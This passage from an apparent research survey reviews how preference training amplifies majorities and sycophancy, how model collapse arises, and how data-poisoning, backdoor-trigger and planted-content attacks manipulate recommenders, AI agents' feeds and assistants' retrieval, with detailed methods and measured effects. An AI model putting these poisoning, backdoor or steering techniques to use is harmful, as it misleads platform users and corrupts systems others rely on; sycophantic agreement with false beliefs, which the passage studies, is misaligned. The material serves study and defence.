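For two answers, the odds of coffee after training are therefore the reference model's odds times the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. Here the vote odds are 550/500 = 1.1. At β = 0.1 the power is 10, and 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.6, so the model suggests coffee about 72% of the time.

| Share of votes for coffee | Trained model, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
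|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 52.4% (50 false votes added) | 52.4% | 55% | 72% |
| 55% (an honest taste) | 55% | 60% | 88% |

The formula gives false and honest votes equal weight. As β approaches zero, the probability of the majority answer approaches 100%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 51% majority. The effect of false votes depends on the attacker's share of the total. If 10,000 honest votes split evenly, 50 false votes for coffee raise coffee's probability to only 52.5% at β = 0.1.

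Setting β to 1 gives less protection if a developer repeats training on the same votes, using the newly trained model as the reference each time. The odds multiply again in each round, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1.

The trained model's answers also depend on the reference model's leanings. Xiao and colleagues point out that the trained model's shares match the votes only if β is 1 and the reference model is neutral between the answers. If the reference model picks coffee 90% of the time and the raters are evenly split, the trained model also picks coffee 90% of the time. False votes add little to the share of an answer that starts near zero. At β = 0.1, the same 50 votes raise an answer from 1% to about 2.6%. Attackers should therefore find it easier to tip a close choice than to make a model give an answer it almost never gave before.

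Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear. They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which in theory makes the model's preferences match the split among raters exactly. Applying the term to all answers made one small model produce very unnatural text, so they limited it to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on one model and 41% on another.

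Amplifying the majority's answer is sometimes desirable. If 55% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 88% of the time is more accurate than one that matches the votes. The same amplification is harmful when the majority is wrong, or when the question is a matter of taste and the minority's answer disappears.

Honest raters can make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to questions in which the user states a false belief. With gentle training (a large β in the notation used here), agreement increases if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, this happens exactly when the log-odds ln[P/(1 − P)] average above zero, where P is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting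 one.

Raters can favor the agreeing answer in most pairs and still leave that average below zero. Suppose they choose agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs of answers but only 5% of the time on a tenth. The average is then about −0.11, and gentle training makes the model agree less. Harder training can make it agree more, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards begin to dominate.

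To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. The proofs assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has limited data and doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the percentages in the table are what the formula gives under those assumptions, not forecasts for a particular chatbot.

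### When a model's outputs return as training data

People also post generated text online, where developers collect it to train the next model. Models trained on the outputs of earlier ones can decline, which is called model collapse. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues first formalised model collapse and demonstrated it in a small language model, OPT-125m. They traced it to three kinds of error that build up over the generations: a finite sample misses rare material, a model may be unable to represent some patterns, and training may not find the best model available.

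Sampling error alone can erase a subject permanently. Suppose 1% of a model's travel writing is about hostels, and its successor trains on 100 samples of that writing. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them mentions hostels. If those samples are the only source, the successor can't learn about hostels, and neither can the models that train on its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data.

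Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most of this work had assumed that each generation's data replace the previous data. On the web, new text mostly joins the old. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where the average test error after n generations is:

- Replacing: E × n
- Accumulating: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E

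E is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone. After 100 generations, the error is 100E if each generation's data replace the previous data, and 1.63E if the data accumulate. When data accumulate, generation i contributes 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds E/i² to the squared error.

The larger training set explains only part of the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow at the same rate but filled it entirely with the latest model's output, the error still grew without limit, though only logarithmically.

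They also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones made each generation of models worse, while adding generated stories to the originals left test error the same or lower. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the loss of an original dataset more directly than the loss of human writing. In a similar experiment on pictures of faces, adding generated images to the originals slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images.

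The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that each generation adds the same amount of data with fresh random noise, and that nobody discards the original data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites later work showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only under further regularity conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the error is limited, the final model can be worse than one trained on real data alone.

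A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another. Damage came from drifting sources, and a model trained only on another model's output stayed stable if that other model learned only from stable sources.

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict, and argues that researchers and the press have turned complicated findings into an oversimplified threat. For example, a model whose average error is bounded cannot collapse in the sense of error growing without limit, but it could still lose rare subjects such as the hostels.

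The regression proof also leaves out selection, although people usually choose which outputs to post. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeatedly retrained an image generator on outputs selected to match simulated preferences. With honest selection, the generator produced more and more images of airplanes, the most preferred category. Malicious selection moved its output away from those preferences. Mixing in real images brought the output closer to the real data, but a limited number was not enough to defend against malicious selection.

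## Simulations: fake ratings and clicks in recommenders

Researchers usually test fake profiles on recorded data. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained a recommender on MovieLens-100K, a public dataset of 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. They counted how many of those people had a chosen target film among their top ten recommendations. They then added fake profiles to the data, retrained the recommender from scratch and counted again. The difference between the two counts is the attack's effect.

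Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different recommendations each time. Huang and colleagues therefore trained each recommender 30 times and averaged the results, usually over ten target items.

Most studies limit both the number of fake accounts and the number of items each can rate. In *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider the limit on ratings per account necessary because some shops accept ratings only from buyers, so an attacker might have to buy an item for each fake rating.

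### How attackers fill a fake profile

To promote an item, a fake profile usually gives it the top rating. Most of the other entries are filler items, which make the account look like a real person's and link the promoted item to other items. Some profiles also contain selected items, which the attacker picks by hand to reach a particular audience.

| Profile type | How the attacker chooses the other items |
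|---|---|
| Random | At random, with scores that follow the dataset's overall spread of ratings |
| Average | At random, with scores near each item's public average |
| Bandwagon | Some very popular items, and the rest at random |
| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, such as horror films, plus fillers |
| Optimised | Items that should help the target most, according to a surrogate model |
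| Generated | Items and scores that a neural network produces in imitation of real profiles |
| Copied | The items in a real user's profile |
| Agent-run | Items that a language model picks in rounds, depending on how earlier rounds went |

The random and average attacks go back to Lam and Riedl, but in later versions each fake account rates a small sample of items instead of the whole catalogue. In Huang and colleagues' bandwagon attack, each account rates 30 filler items, of which three come from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and 27 from the rest.

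Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) designed an early optimised attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*. They deliberately assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows everything about the recommender and looks for the most effective false ratings that still resemble normal behaviour.

The optimised attack by Huang and colleagues also varies the fake accounts. Each time the program uses a film as filler, it becomes less likely to pick that film for the next account (10% less likely on MovieLens-100K). This links the target to a wider range of films, and so to more kinds of viewers.

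Lin and colleagues generate profiles with two neural networks trained against each other. One network turns real users' profiles into fake ones, and the other is trained to tell the fakes from real profiles. The first is trained to produce fakes that the second mistakes for real and that promote the target on a surrogate recommender. According to *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), newer generators use diffusion, a technique best known from image generation. CopyAttack instead takes profiles from real users, because some detectors look for signs of artificial construction.

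*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one language-model agent coordinates a group of fake accounts. In each round, the agent tells each account whether to explore, build up an ordinary-looking history, promote the target item or stay inactive. It monitors the recommendations its accounts receive and slows down if the site seems to be ignoring their ratings.

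### Large multiples of small numbers

Huang and colleagues report that, in a simulation using data from the music site Last.fm, adding 5% fake accounts put unpopular artists in the top ten recommendations of about 52.6 times as many users. Before the attack, an unpopular artist appeared on average in the top ten of 0.03% of the dataset's 701 users, which is less than one person. Afterwards the figure was 1.61%, or about 11 people.

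The optimised attack used 35 fake accounts and required the attacker to know the recommender's design, settings and training data. Random profiles, which need almost no knowledge, reached 1.18% of users, or about eight people, so optimisation added roughly three people. Optimisation helped more on MovieLens-100K, where 47 fake accounts brought unpopular films from zero to 2.06% of users, compared with 0.33% for the best alternative attack.

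On the larger MovieLens-1M dataset, which has 6,040 users, 302 fake accounts raised the share of users shown a randomly chosen film from 0.17% to 0.99%, or about 50 more people per film. In all of these tests, the attack used more fake accounts than it gained viewers.

In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ten earlier attacks on three datasets, the largest with 52,643 Amazon book customers. They set the number of fake accounts at 1% of real users and counted an attack as successful for a user if at least one of five target items entered that user's top 20. They also strengthened five of the attacks with their own method.

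For a widely used embedding model called WRMF, the best result on each dataset was:

| Dataset | Real users | Fake accounts | Users who see a target | Extra viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,014 | 60 | 6.1% → 8.1% | about 117 |
| Gowalla (check-ins) | 13,149 | 131 | 1.2% → 1.6% | about 58 |
| Amazon books | 52,643 | 526 | 0.16% → 0.21% | about 26 |

The same poisoning rate achieved much less on the larger datasets. Each fake account gained about two viewers on MovieLens, but on Amazon it took about 20 fake accounts to gain one viewer. Random profiles on Amazon gained about one viewer in total. Each fake Amazon customer could interact with up to 57 books, so the best attack may have used about 30,000 false interactions to gain 26 viewers. On the other four recommenders, the best attacks gained between 21 and 48 viewers.

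These datasets differ in catalogue size as well as number of users. The catalogue grows from 3,232 films to 91,599 books, which leaves far more items competing for the same 20 places. Xie and colleagues give this as the reason extra fake accounts helped less on Gowalla than on MovieLens.

Xie and colleagues added a method to deal with the risk that a platform's model differs from the attacker's surrogate. After training the surrogate, they shift its parameters slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most, then improve the fake profiles against this harder version. On MovieLens-1M, Tang and colleagues' attack raised exposure under a different recommender from 2.9% to 3.3%, and adding the method raised exposure to 4.3%.

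Nguyen and colleagues report larger gains for their agents. On MovieLens-100K, the share of test users reached by unpopular films rose from 0.18% to 4.0%, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier attack. On Netflix data, it rose from 0.06% to 1.8%, compared with 0.6%. Every attack had the same budget, but Nguyen and colleagues do not state how many fake accounts they used for these results, so the gain per account is unknown.

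A campaign took about 24 minutes of computing, whereas some earlier methods needed hours of training for each new target. An attack using a small language model with 2 billion parameters still reached 2.2% of users, about half the share reached with a leading commercial model. Designing profiles with agents therefore takes little computing, but the attacker still has to obtain the accounts.

### Promotion through an intermediate item

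In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for an attack that works when far fewer than 1% of a service's accounts are fake. Suppose a seller wants to promote an obscure cookbook to people who mostly read travel books. The attack first finds a book that is easier to promote to those readers, such as a food guide to Italy. The fake accounts then interact with both books, so the recommender learns to associate the two and recommends the cookbook along with the guide.

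Mao and colleagues call the intermediate book a trigger item, by analogy with backdoors. To find it, they run one round of poisoning for each candidate on a surrogate model and choose the item that responds most. They then adjust the rest of each fake profile to promote both items, weighted equally. Searching all 20,679 books took more than three hours, but searching only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

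On Amazon Books, with 0.1% fake accounts, the target appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the intended users. With 0.05% fake accounts, it did so for 0.38% of them. The comparison attack, by Tang and colleagues, scored zero at both rates.

These percentages come from very small numbers. Mao and colleagues held out half of the dataset's 21,965 users for testing and calculated the number of fake accounts from the other half, which gave ten at the higher rate and five at the lower. The percentages fit a target group of about 1,050 people. If that was its size, the attack reached 12 people with ten fake accounts and four people with five.

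The group also consisted of people with similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues targeted a random third of users instead, the attack reached 0.40% at the higher rate and 0.01% at the lower rate.

The comparison attack did not always fail. In separate runs on randomly chosen users, it reached 0.31% and 0.15%, while the indirect attack reached 0.74% and 0.19%. At the lower rate, the two attacks differed by less than the variation between runs. On MovieLens-1M, a single fake account appeared to raise a target from 5.8% to 6.2%, but two unattacked baselines for the same recommender differed by about half a percentage point.

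The indirect attack seems to help at very low rates, especially when the intended audience has similar tastes. On a large service, it would need more fake accounts if its effect depends on their share of all accounts rather than their number.

| Test | Fake accounts used | Share of users who see the target | Accounts at the same rate on a service with a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Last.fm, unpopular artists | 35 (5%) | 0.03% → 1.61% | 50,000 |
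| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M, random films | 302 (5%) | 0.17% → 0.99% | 50,000 |
| Xie and colleagues, Amazon books | 526 (1%) | 0.16% → 0.21% | 10,000 |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon Books, similar users | 10 (0.1%) | 0% → 1.14% | 1,000 |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon Books, similar users | 5 (0.05%) | 0% → 0.38% | 500 |

An attacker would need the numbers in the last column if the share of fake accounts matters. If the absolute number matters instead, ten accounts might still work on a large service, but perhaps affect only a dozen people. These simulations can't show which matters, because none of them changes the number of real users while keeping the catalogue and people's habits the same.

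### Attacks that learn from another site

An attacker may not be able to see the target site's data. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the requirements of earlier attacks in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*. All the optimised and generated attacks in their comparison needed the full table of which users interacted with which items. Some other methods did not need this table, but had to query the recommender repeatedly and adjust their fake profiles based on the results.

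Their alternative trains on one site and attacks another, even if the two share no users or items. It treats the training site's data as a network linking each user to the items they used, and learns general patterns from it, such as how items that share users tend to cluster.

The attacker then collects at most 10% of the target site's data, starting from a popular item and following links to its buyers and their other purchases. The program estimates what the network would look like after a successful attack and fills the fake profiles with items that would share users with the target in that network. It also needs to know roughly how many users and items the site has, and it needs a list of people who have already used the target item.

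Zeng and colleagues trained the program on reviews from Yelp and added 50 fake profiles to each of three other datasets, which had between 780 and 2,928 users, so fake accounts equalled 1.7% to 6.4% of real ones. The results varied greatly. Against WRMF on car products, the cross-system attack put the target in the top 50 recommendations for 92% of users, compared with 31% for random profiles. But against another recommender on tools and home improvement products, the cross-system attack reached only 20% of users, compared with 88% for random profiles.

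On data from the film site FilmTrust, one recommender showed the target to about 97% of users under every attack. The main comparison has no unattacked baseline, so it is unclear how much of that 97% came from the fake profiles. The FilmTrust dataset has only 721 items, so a list of 50 covers about 7% of them. The tests support the idea that an attacker can learn useful patterns elsewhere, but they are weak evidence of how many new viewers a real campaign would gain.

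### What the simulations leave out

Researchers often remove rarely used items from their datasets, although a new seller would most want to promote those items. Huang and colleagues dropped Last.fm users and artists with fewer than ten interactions, which cut the number of artists from 17,632 to 1,594. The "unpopular" artists that remained had only ten or eleven listeners each. Adding 35 fake listeners made roughly three-quarters of an artist's audience fake, which a real music service might well notice.

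The datasets are also small and often old. Researchers in 2026 still use a MovieLens dataset about the size of the one Lam and Riedl used in 2004. Even the Amazon books test includes only 52,643 customers, far fewer than a large shop has.

Studies also commonly assume that the attacker has full access to the data. According to *Spattack*, earlier attacks generally have limited effect even with full access. Zeng and colleagues relax this assumption the most, but they test on the smallest datasets.

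The simulations share the theory's assumption that the platform trains on every fake profile. Mao and colleagues point out that a real attacker would also face the cost of registering accounts, checks on the timing of activity, and software that looks for bots, anomalies and fraud networks. They warn against reading their results as direct evidence about industrial platforms. Lin and colleagues note that producing false clicks may require bots that open the same page repeatedly, which could itself arouse suspicion.

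The simulations also simplify by retraining the model from scratch, while many services update theirs continually. The recorded users never respond to what the poisoned recommender shows them, so the simulations leave out the feedback loop that could strengthen an attack on a live site.

### Real fraudulent reviews in place of simulated ones

Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, used suspected fraud already in the data. They trained a recommender on Amazon and Yelp reviews, then removed everything written by suspected fraudsters and trained it again. For Yelp, a suspect was anyone with at least one review that the site's filter had rejected. For Amazon, it was anyone who had given a product four or five stars in a review that other customers mostly rated unhelpful.

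The suspects made up 3% to 20% of accounts, often a far larger share than in the simulations. Yet their reviews shifted predicted ratings by only 0.047 to 0.15 points on average, while earlier simulations had produced shifts of 0.5 to 1.5. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the real shifts were too small to promote or demote the targeted products.

The two ranges may not be directly comparable. A simulated attacker aims every fake account at one or a few items, while real fraudsters write about many businesses. A large effect on one restaurant could disappear in an average over all the businesses.

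The averages also hid differences between users. With the suspected fraud included, 26.6% of honest users in the Yelp restaurant data got worse recommendations. The figure was 5.6% for Amazon health products, 4% for Yelp hotels and 0.7% for Amazon beauty products. Those affected were mainly users who nearly always agreed with the majority and users who often disagreed with it.

The fraud labels are approximate. An honest customer who wrote an enthusiastic but useless Amazon review counted as a fraudster, and removing a suspect's reviews could remove honest ones too. The loss of honest reviews may be why predictions for beauty products became slightly less accurate after the clean-up. Fraudsters who had got past Yelp's filter remained in both versions of the data, so the comparison could not measure their effect.

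## Simulations: false text and images in recommenders that read content

A recommender that learns only from ratings and clicks can't link a new desk lamp to any customer until people start to click on or rate it, because the lamp is only an identifier in its data. A recommender that reads content can link it to customers on the first day, because the lamp's title and photograph resemble those of lamps that people already buy. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe this help with new items as a common use of language models.

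When a recommender reads content, an attacker can manipulate titles, pictures and reviews as well as inject fake accounts. Most of the attacks in this section do both.

### Reviews for fake profiles

Some recommenders learn from the text of reviews as well as the ratings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called RAGAN that gives each fake profile both ratings and written reviews. Their earlier attack used GPT-2 to write the reviews, an old language model whose text was often repetitive, illogical or wrong about the product. The earlier attack also required access to all of the platform's records, while RAGAN needs only part of them.

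RAGAN bases each fake account on a real person who has rated products similar to the target but not the target itself. A neural network varies that person's ratings, and the target gets the top score. For each product in the profile, the program finds products with similar photographs and collects genuine reviews of them that gave the same rating. It favours reviews that cover many of the product's features and gives them as examples to a newer model, which writes the fake review. A randomly chosen style, such as that of a customer who cares mostly about price, makes the accounts less alike. A sample review of a guitar tuner praises its colour display and describes using it on dimly lit stages.

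Two more networks guide the process. One is a surrogate recommender that reads reviews, and the other is a detector that tries to tell fake profiles from real ones. The attack minimises

λ × (promotion loss) + (1 − λ) × (detection loss)

where a λ close to 1 favours reach and a λ close to 0 favours stealth. Yang and colleagues report that RAGAN outperformed earlier attacks both at working on unfamiliar recommenders and at avoiding detection. They also expect the reviews to persuade shoppers directly, but a simulation with recorded users can't test that.

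### Reworded titles and a hidden prompt

When a language model generates the recommendations itself, its prompt contains the platform's instructions and the person's history. Earlier studies often let the attacker see the prompt or the model. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid both from the attacker.

The program finds the prompt by trial and error. A language model receives histories and the purchases that followed, and proposes instructions that could connect them. The program scores each proposal on a surrogate recommender, combines the best two, makes random changes to others and repeats until the top score stops rising. The surrogate learns from 20% of the real records and from the target recommender's answers to a limited number of queries.

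The attacker then rewrites the target's title in the style of items that the surrogate often recommends, and checks that the meaning stays close to the original. For example, an eyebrow pencil's title gained "long-wearing" and a weight. The attacker also adds fake accounts equal in number to 2% of real users. Each fake history starts with a popular item and continues with items that keep it close to the average real history.

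On Amazon beauty products, the attack used about 800 fake accounts and raised the share of users with a target in their top ten from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about four to about 16 of the dataset's 40,226 users. On Goodreads, a site for book readers, it put no target in anyone's top ten. It put one in the top 50 of 0.0657% of users, or about four people, and inserting stray punctuation into the titles did equally well without any fake accounts.

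The test was also easier than a real attack in one way, because the surrogate and the target recommender were both built on Llama 3.2 models and differed mainly in size. A real attacker could not count on such a close match.

### Pictures and text together

A multimodal recommender combines an item's text and picture into a single representation. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives some protection, because if an attacker alters only the picture, the text still ties the representation to the item's real meaning. They tested two attacks from Liu and Larson (2021) that slightly change the pixels of a product photo. The first raises the item's predicted score across all users, and the second makes the recommender's representation of the photo resemble that of a popular item's photo. On Amazon clothing data, the first attack put an unpopular target item in the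 top 20 for 8.7% of users, and the second did so for 12.5%.

VENOMREC alters the target item's image and text together, moving their combined representation towards the average for best-selling items in the same category. In each round, it finds the words and image patches that most affect the combined representation, adjusts the patches slightly and replaces some of the words. It then rechecks which parts matter most. The altered content enters the training data through the attacker's accounts, along with histories that include the target.

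With 0.1% of accounts under the attacker's control, or about 39 in the clothing data, the target went from no one's top 20 to 71.7% of users' top 20. Guan and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time:

| What the attacker manipulates | Share of users with the target in their top 20 |
|---|---|
| Histories only | 26.7% |
| Histories and picture | 41.7% |
| Histories, picture and text, altered separately | 56.2% |
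| Histories, picture and text, altered together | 71.7% |

This is roughly 700 viewers per account, whereas the attacks with fake ratings and clicks often gained fewer than one viewer per account. The attack also worked on a recommender with a different design and on data from a short-video service.

A real shop may be less exposed than this. Without an attack, the recommender put people's actual next purchase in the top 20 for 34% of users, which is surprisingly accurate for a catalogue of 23,033 items. If the test ranked only a short list of candidates that included the target, as some tests do, the exposure figures are much too high for a full catalogue.

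The choice of recommender also made a large difference. With a larger language model and data on toys, simply inserting the target at random points in users' histories reached 95.4% of users, almost as many as VENOMREC's 96.5%.

Finally, the image part of the attack changes the numbers that an image encoder produces, which is the form in which the datasets supply the pictures. A seller can upload only a photograph, so they would have to find one that the encoder turns into the right numbers.

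### Promotion that depends on a trigger

A generative recommender gives each item a short code and produces the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words. In one test dataset, a digital caliper has the code 104-186-66 and a digital angle gauge has 104-196-253. At each step, the recommender keeps several of the most probable partial codes, and it converts the finished codes back into items.

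In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can promote a target item only to people who have just used a particular popular item, the trigger. The attacker can only add fake histories that end with the trigger followed by the target, and cannot edit titles or codes.

The order of the items mattered a lot. In a test on Amazon data for industrial and scientific products, 1% of training histories were fake. When these histories contained random items followed by the target, how often the target appeared in the top ten after the trigger rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Putting the trigger just before the target raised this rate by 43.3 points.

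AlignPoison improves on this by choosing the items that come before the trigger. The attacker queries the recommender with short histories to find ones that already lead it to suggest the trigger. Among these, the attacker prefers histories made up of often-suggested items, since real users are more likely to have similar histories.

| Dataset | Fake histories | Random items before the trigger | AlignPoison |
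|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | +19.9 points | +36.7 points |
| Industrial products | 1% | +43.3 | +52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | +15.0 | +21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | +33.5 | +33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | +11.3 | +23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | +9.8 | +23.0 |

The simple pairing produced much of the effect, and on office products at 1%, choosing the items carefully added almost nothing. All these figures cover only histories that end with the trigger. If 1% of customers have just used it, a gain of 50 percentage points means that another 0.5% of all customers see the target. A seller might still find that valuable, and such a narrow change barely affects a platform's overall accuracy figures. A standard detector of fake profiles, set to flag 1% of genuine accounts, caught at most 1.2% of the fakes, hardly better than picking accounts at random.

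*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes BadRec, an attack whose trigger is text in an item's title. The attacker adds the trigger to the titles of several items and creates fake users who interact with them. After training, the recommender suggests items with the trigger in their titles to most users regardless of taste, and otherwise behaves normally. Researchers have trained similar backdoors into general-purpose language models.

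The two attacks would suit different sellers. AlignPoison promotes the specific item placed in the fake histories. With BadRec, a seller could in principle promote a new product later just by putting the trigger in its title, for as long as the backdoor survives retraining.

### When the user is an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents run their social media accounts and like posts for them. These agents mostly see what the platform's feed selects, whereas an assistant that searches the open web chooses its own queries. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied how an attacker could gradually take over such an agent's feed.

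They used the scoring rule from OASIS, a simulator of social networks, without its terms for a post's age and its author's popularity:

score(u, p) = sim(u, p) × [1 + w × average of sim(p, q)]

Here u is the user's biography, p is a candidate post, and the average is over the posts q the user liked most recently, normally the last five. The similarity between two embeddings, sim, has a maximum of 1, and w is normally 1. Before the user has liked anything, the score is just sim(u, p).

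Suppose only the 100 highest-scoring posts can appear in the feed, and the lowest of these is an ordinary post with a similarity of 0.80 to the user. A planted post at 0.70 stays out. If the agent has just liked some planted posts at 0.75, and the post at 0.70 has a similarity of 0.95 to those, its score becomes 0.70 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.37. The ordinary post's similarity to the liked posts is about 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so it scores 0.80 × (1 + 0.60) = 1.28 and the planted post takes its place.

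The attacker therefore plants a chain of posts. The first ones closely match the user's biography, and each later stage is a little further from it but still close to the stage before. In this example, the post at 0.70 needs a similarity of at least 0.83 to the liked posts to get in, so a large jump would fail. However long the chain is, a planted post's similarity to the user cannot fall below σ/(2 − σ²), where σ is the ordinary cut-off. This limit is about 0.59 when σ is 0.80.

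Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 50 user profiles, one at a time, with 2,000 ordinary posts. For each user, they planted 200 posts in five stages, all at the start. In each of 400 rounds, the software drew ten posts at random from the top 100, and the agent chose which to like.

The stages appeared in order. Posts from the final stage first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on which of six language models acted as the agent. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 planted posts reached the top 100 only because earlier likes boosted them, as their similarity to the user was otherwise too low. The agents liked 32 to 57 of these.

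The chain worked whether or not the agents liked planted posts more often than ordinary ones. GPT-5.4-mini liked 12–18% of planted posts, depending on the writing style, compared with 6% of ordinary posts. GPT-5.4-nano liked both kinds at similar rates. Planted posts also took up much of the feed of agents running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents.

The chain was less necessary than the theory suggests. When Xing and colleagues planted only the final stage, its posts still reached 40 of the 50 users, because some ordinary posts were similar enough to take the place of the earlier stages. Adding earlier stages raised this to all 50.

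The simulated feed also never received new posts, and a post disappeared once the agent had liked it. As the best matches ran out, less similar posts would have moved up somewhat even without an attack. On a real network, new posts on the user's favourite subjects would compete with the planted ones. The study measured what the agent saw and liked, but not whether the posts changed anything else it did for its owner.

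Some more experimental recommenders use language-model agents to represent items as well as users. In AgentCF, a user agent chooses between two films, and then both film agents rewrite their descriptions and the user agent updates its memory. A planted phrase can therefore pass from a film's description to the user agent's memory, and from there to the descriptions of other films.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of AgentCF with 100 user agents and 50 to 200 films. The researchers compromised a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents, and planted ideas such as an obscure film genre. The share of other agents with the planted content in memory rose quickly and then levelled off. Among film agents, the final share was higher when each user considered more films at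 a time or when the same users shared a smaller catalogue. User agents showed no such steady pattern. The researchers used a language model to label which memories contained the planted content. They spot-checked the labels but did not measure the model's error rate against human judgements.

### What the attacker would need on a real platform

| Attack | What an ordinary seller or account holder could plausibly do | What would be harder |
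|---|---|---|
| RAGAN | Collect product details and some public reviews | Get many fake accounts past review checks |
| Prompt-unknown attack | Reword a title; collect part of the public records | Create fake accounts equal to 2% of users; match the platform's type of model |
| VENOMREC | Look up best-sellers; download public text and image models | Find a real photograph that produces the required numbers |
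| AlignPoison | Browse the catalogue; see which items are popular | Query the recommender with any history; supply 0.5–1% of all training histories |
| BadRec | Add a phrase to the titles of its own items | Get enough fake users into the training data |
| The Like Trap | Read a public biography; publish posts | Keep 200 posts online for one victim; find a feed that ranks mainly by this score |
| Attack on AgentCF | Write a misleading item description | Take over a quarter of all agents |

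AlignPoison may not need many queries to work well. On the short-video data, a budget of 100 queries gave a gain of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the full search. But on a site with no public interface for such queries, the attacker would have to build each history through a real account.

Unlike the first five attacks in the table, The Like Trap needs no retraining, because each like changes the next set of scores. Its main drawback is that the attacker has to write a new chain for each victim, which limits the attack to targets worth the effort.

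Rewording a title is the easiest step, since sellers do it every day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried four simple kinds of title change on beauty products, without using fake accounts. The top-ten rate was 0.0105% before the changes and between 0.0079% and 0.0199% after them, which is about three to eight people across all the users in the dataset. Adding typos gave the best result.

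## Experiments: planted comments in what AI assistants retrieve

Almost anyone can comment on a forum that AI assistants search, whereas only a seller can reword a product's title. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often planted comments end up in the assistants' answers.

### From a comment to a recommendation

A planted comment works only if the assistant's searches return the page it is on, any step that selects passages keeps the comment, and the model uses it.

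Attackers can't predict the exact searches, but they may not need to. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Sol Azteca test, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included cancelling an internet contract and finding brunch in Detroit. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, and more than half of those were on Reddit.

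For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that appeared for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single comment on one of those pages could reach both.

User-generated pages also rank highly. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected search results for 225 Chinese shopping queries. At least 52% of the first-ranked results were user-generated, about twice the share at any other rank.

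Generative engine optimisation (GEO), named by analogy with search engine optimisation, means adapting web content so that AI-generated answers use it. According to *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), the 2024 work that introduced GEO relied on techniques such as adding citations and authoritative phrasing. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a later shift from fixed rewriting rules to software that learns what works. An attacker can promote an invented product with the same methods that an honest business can use to describe a real one.

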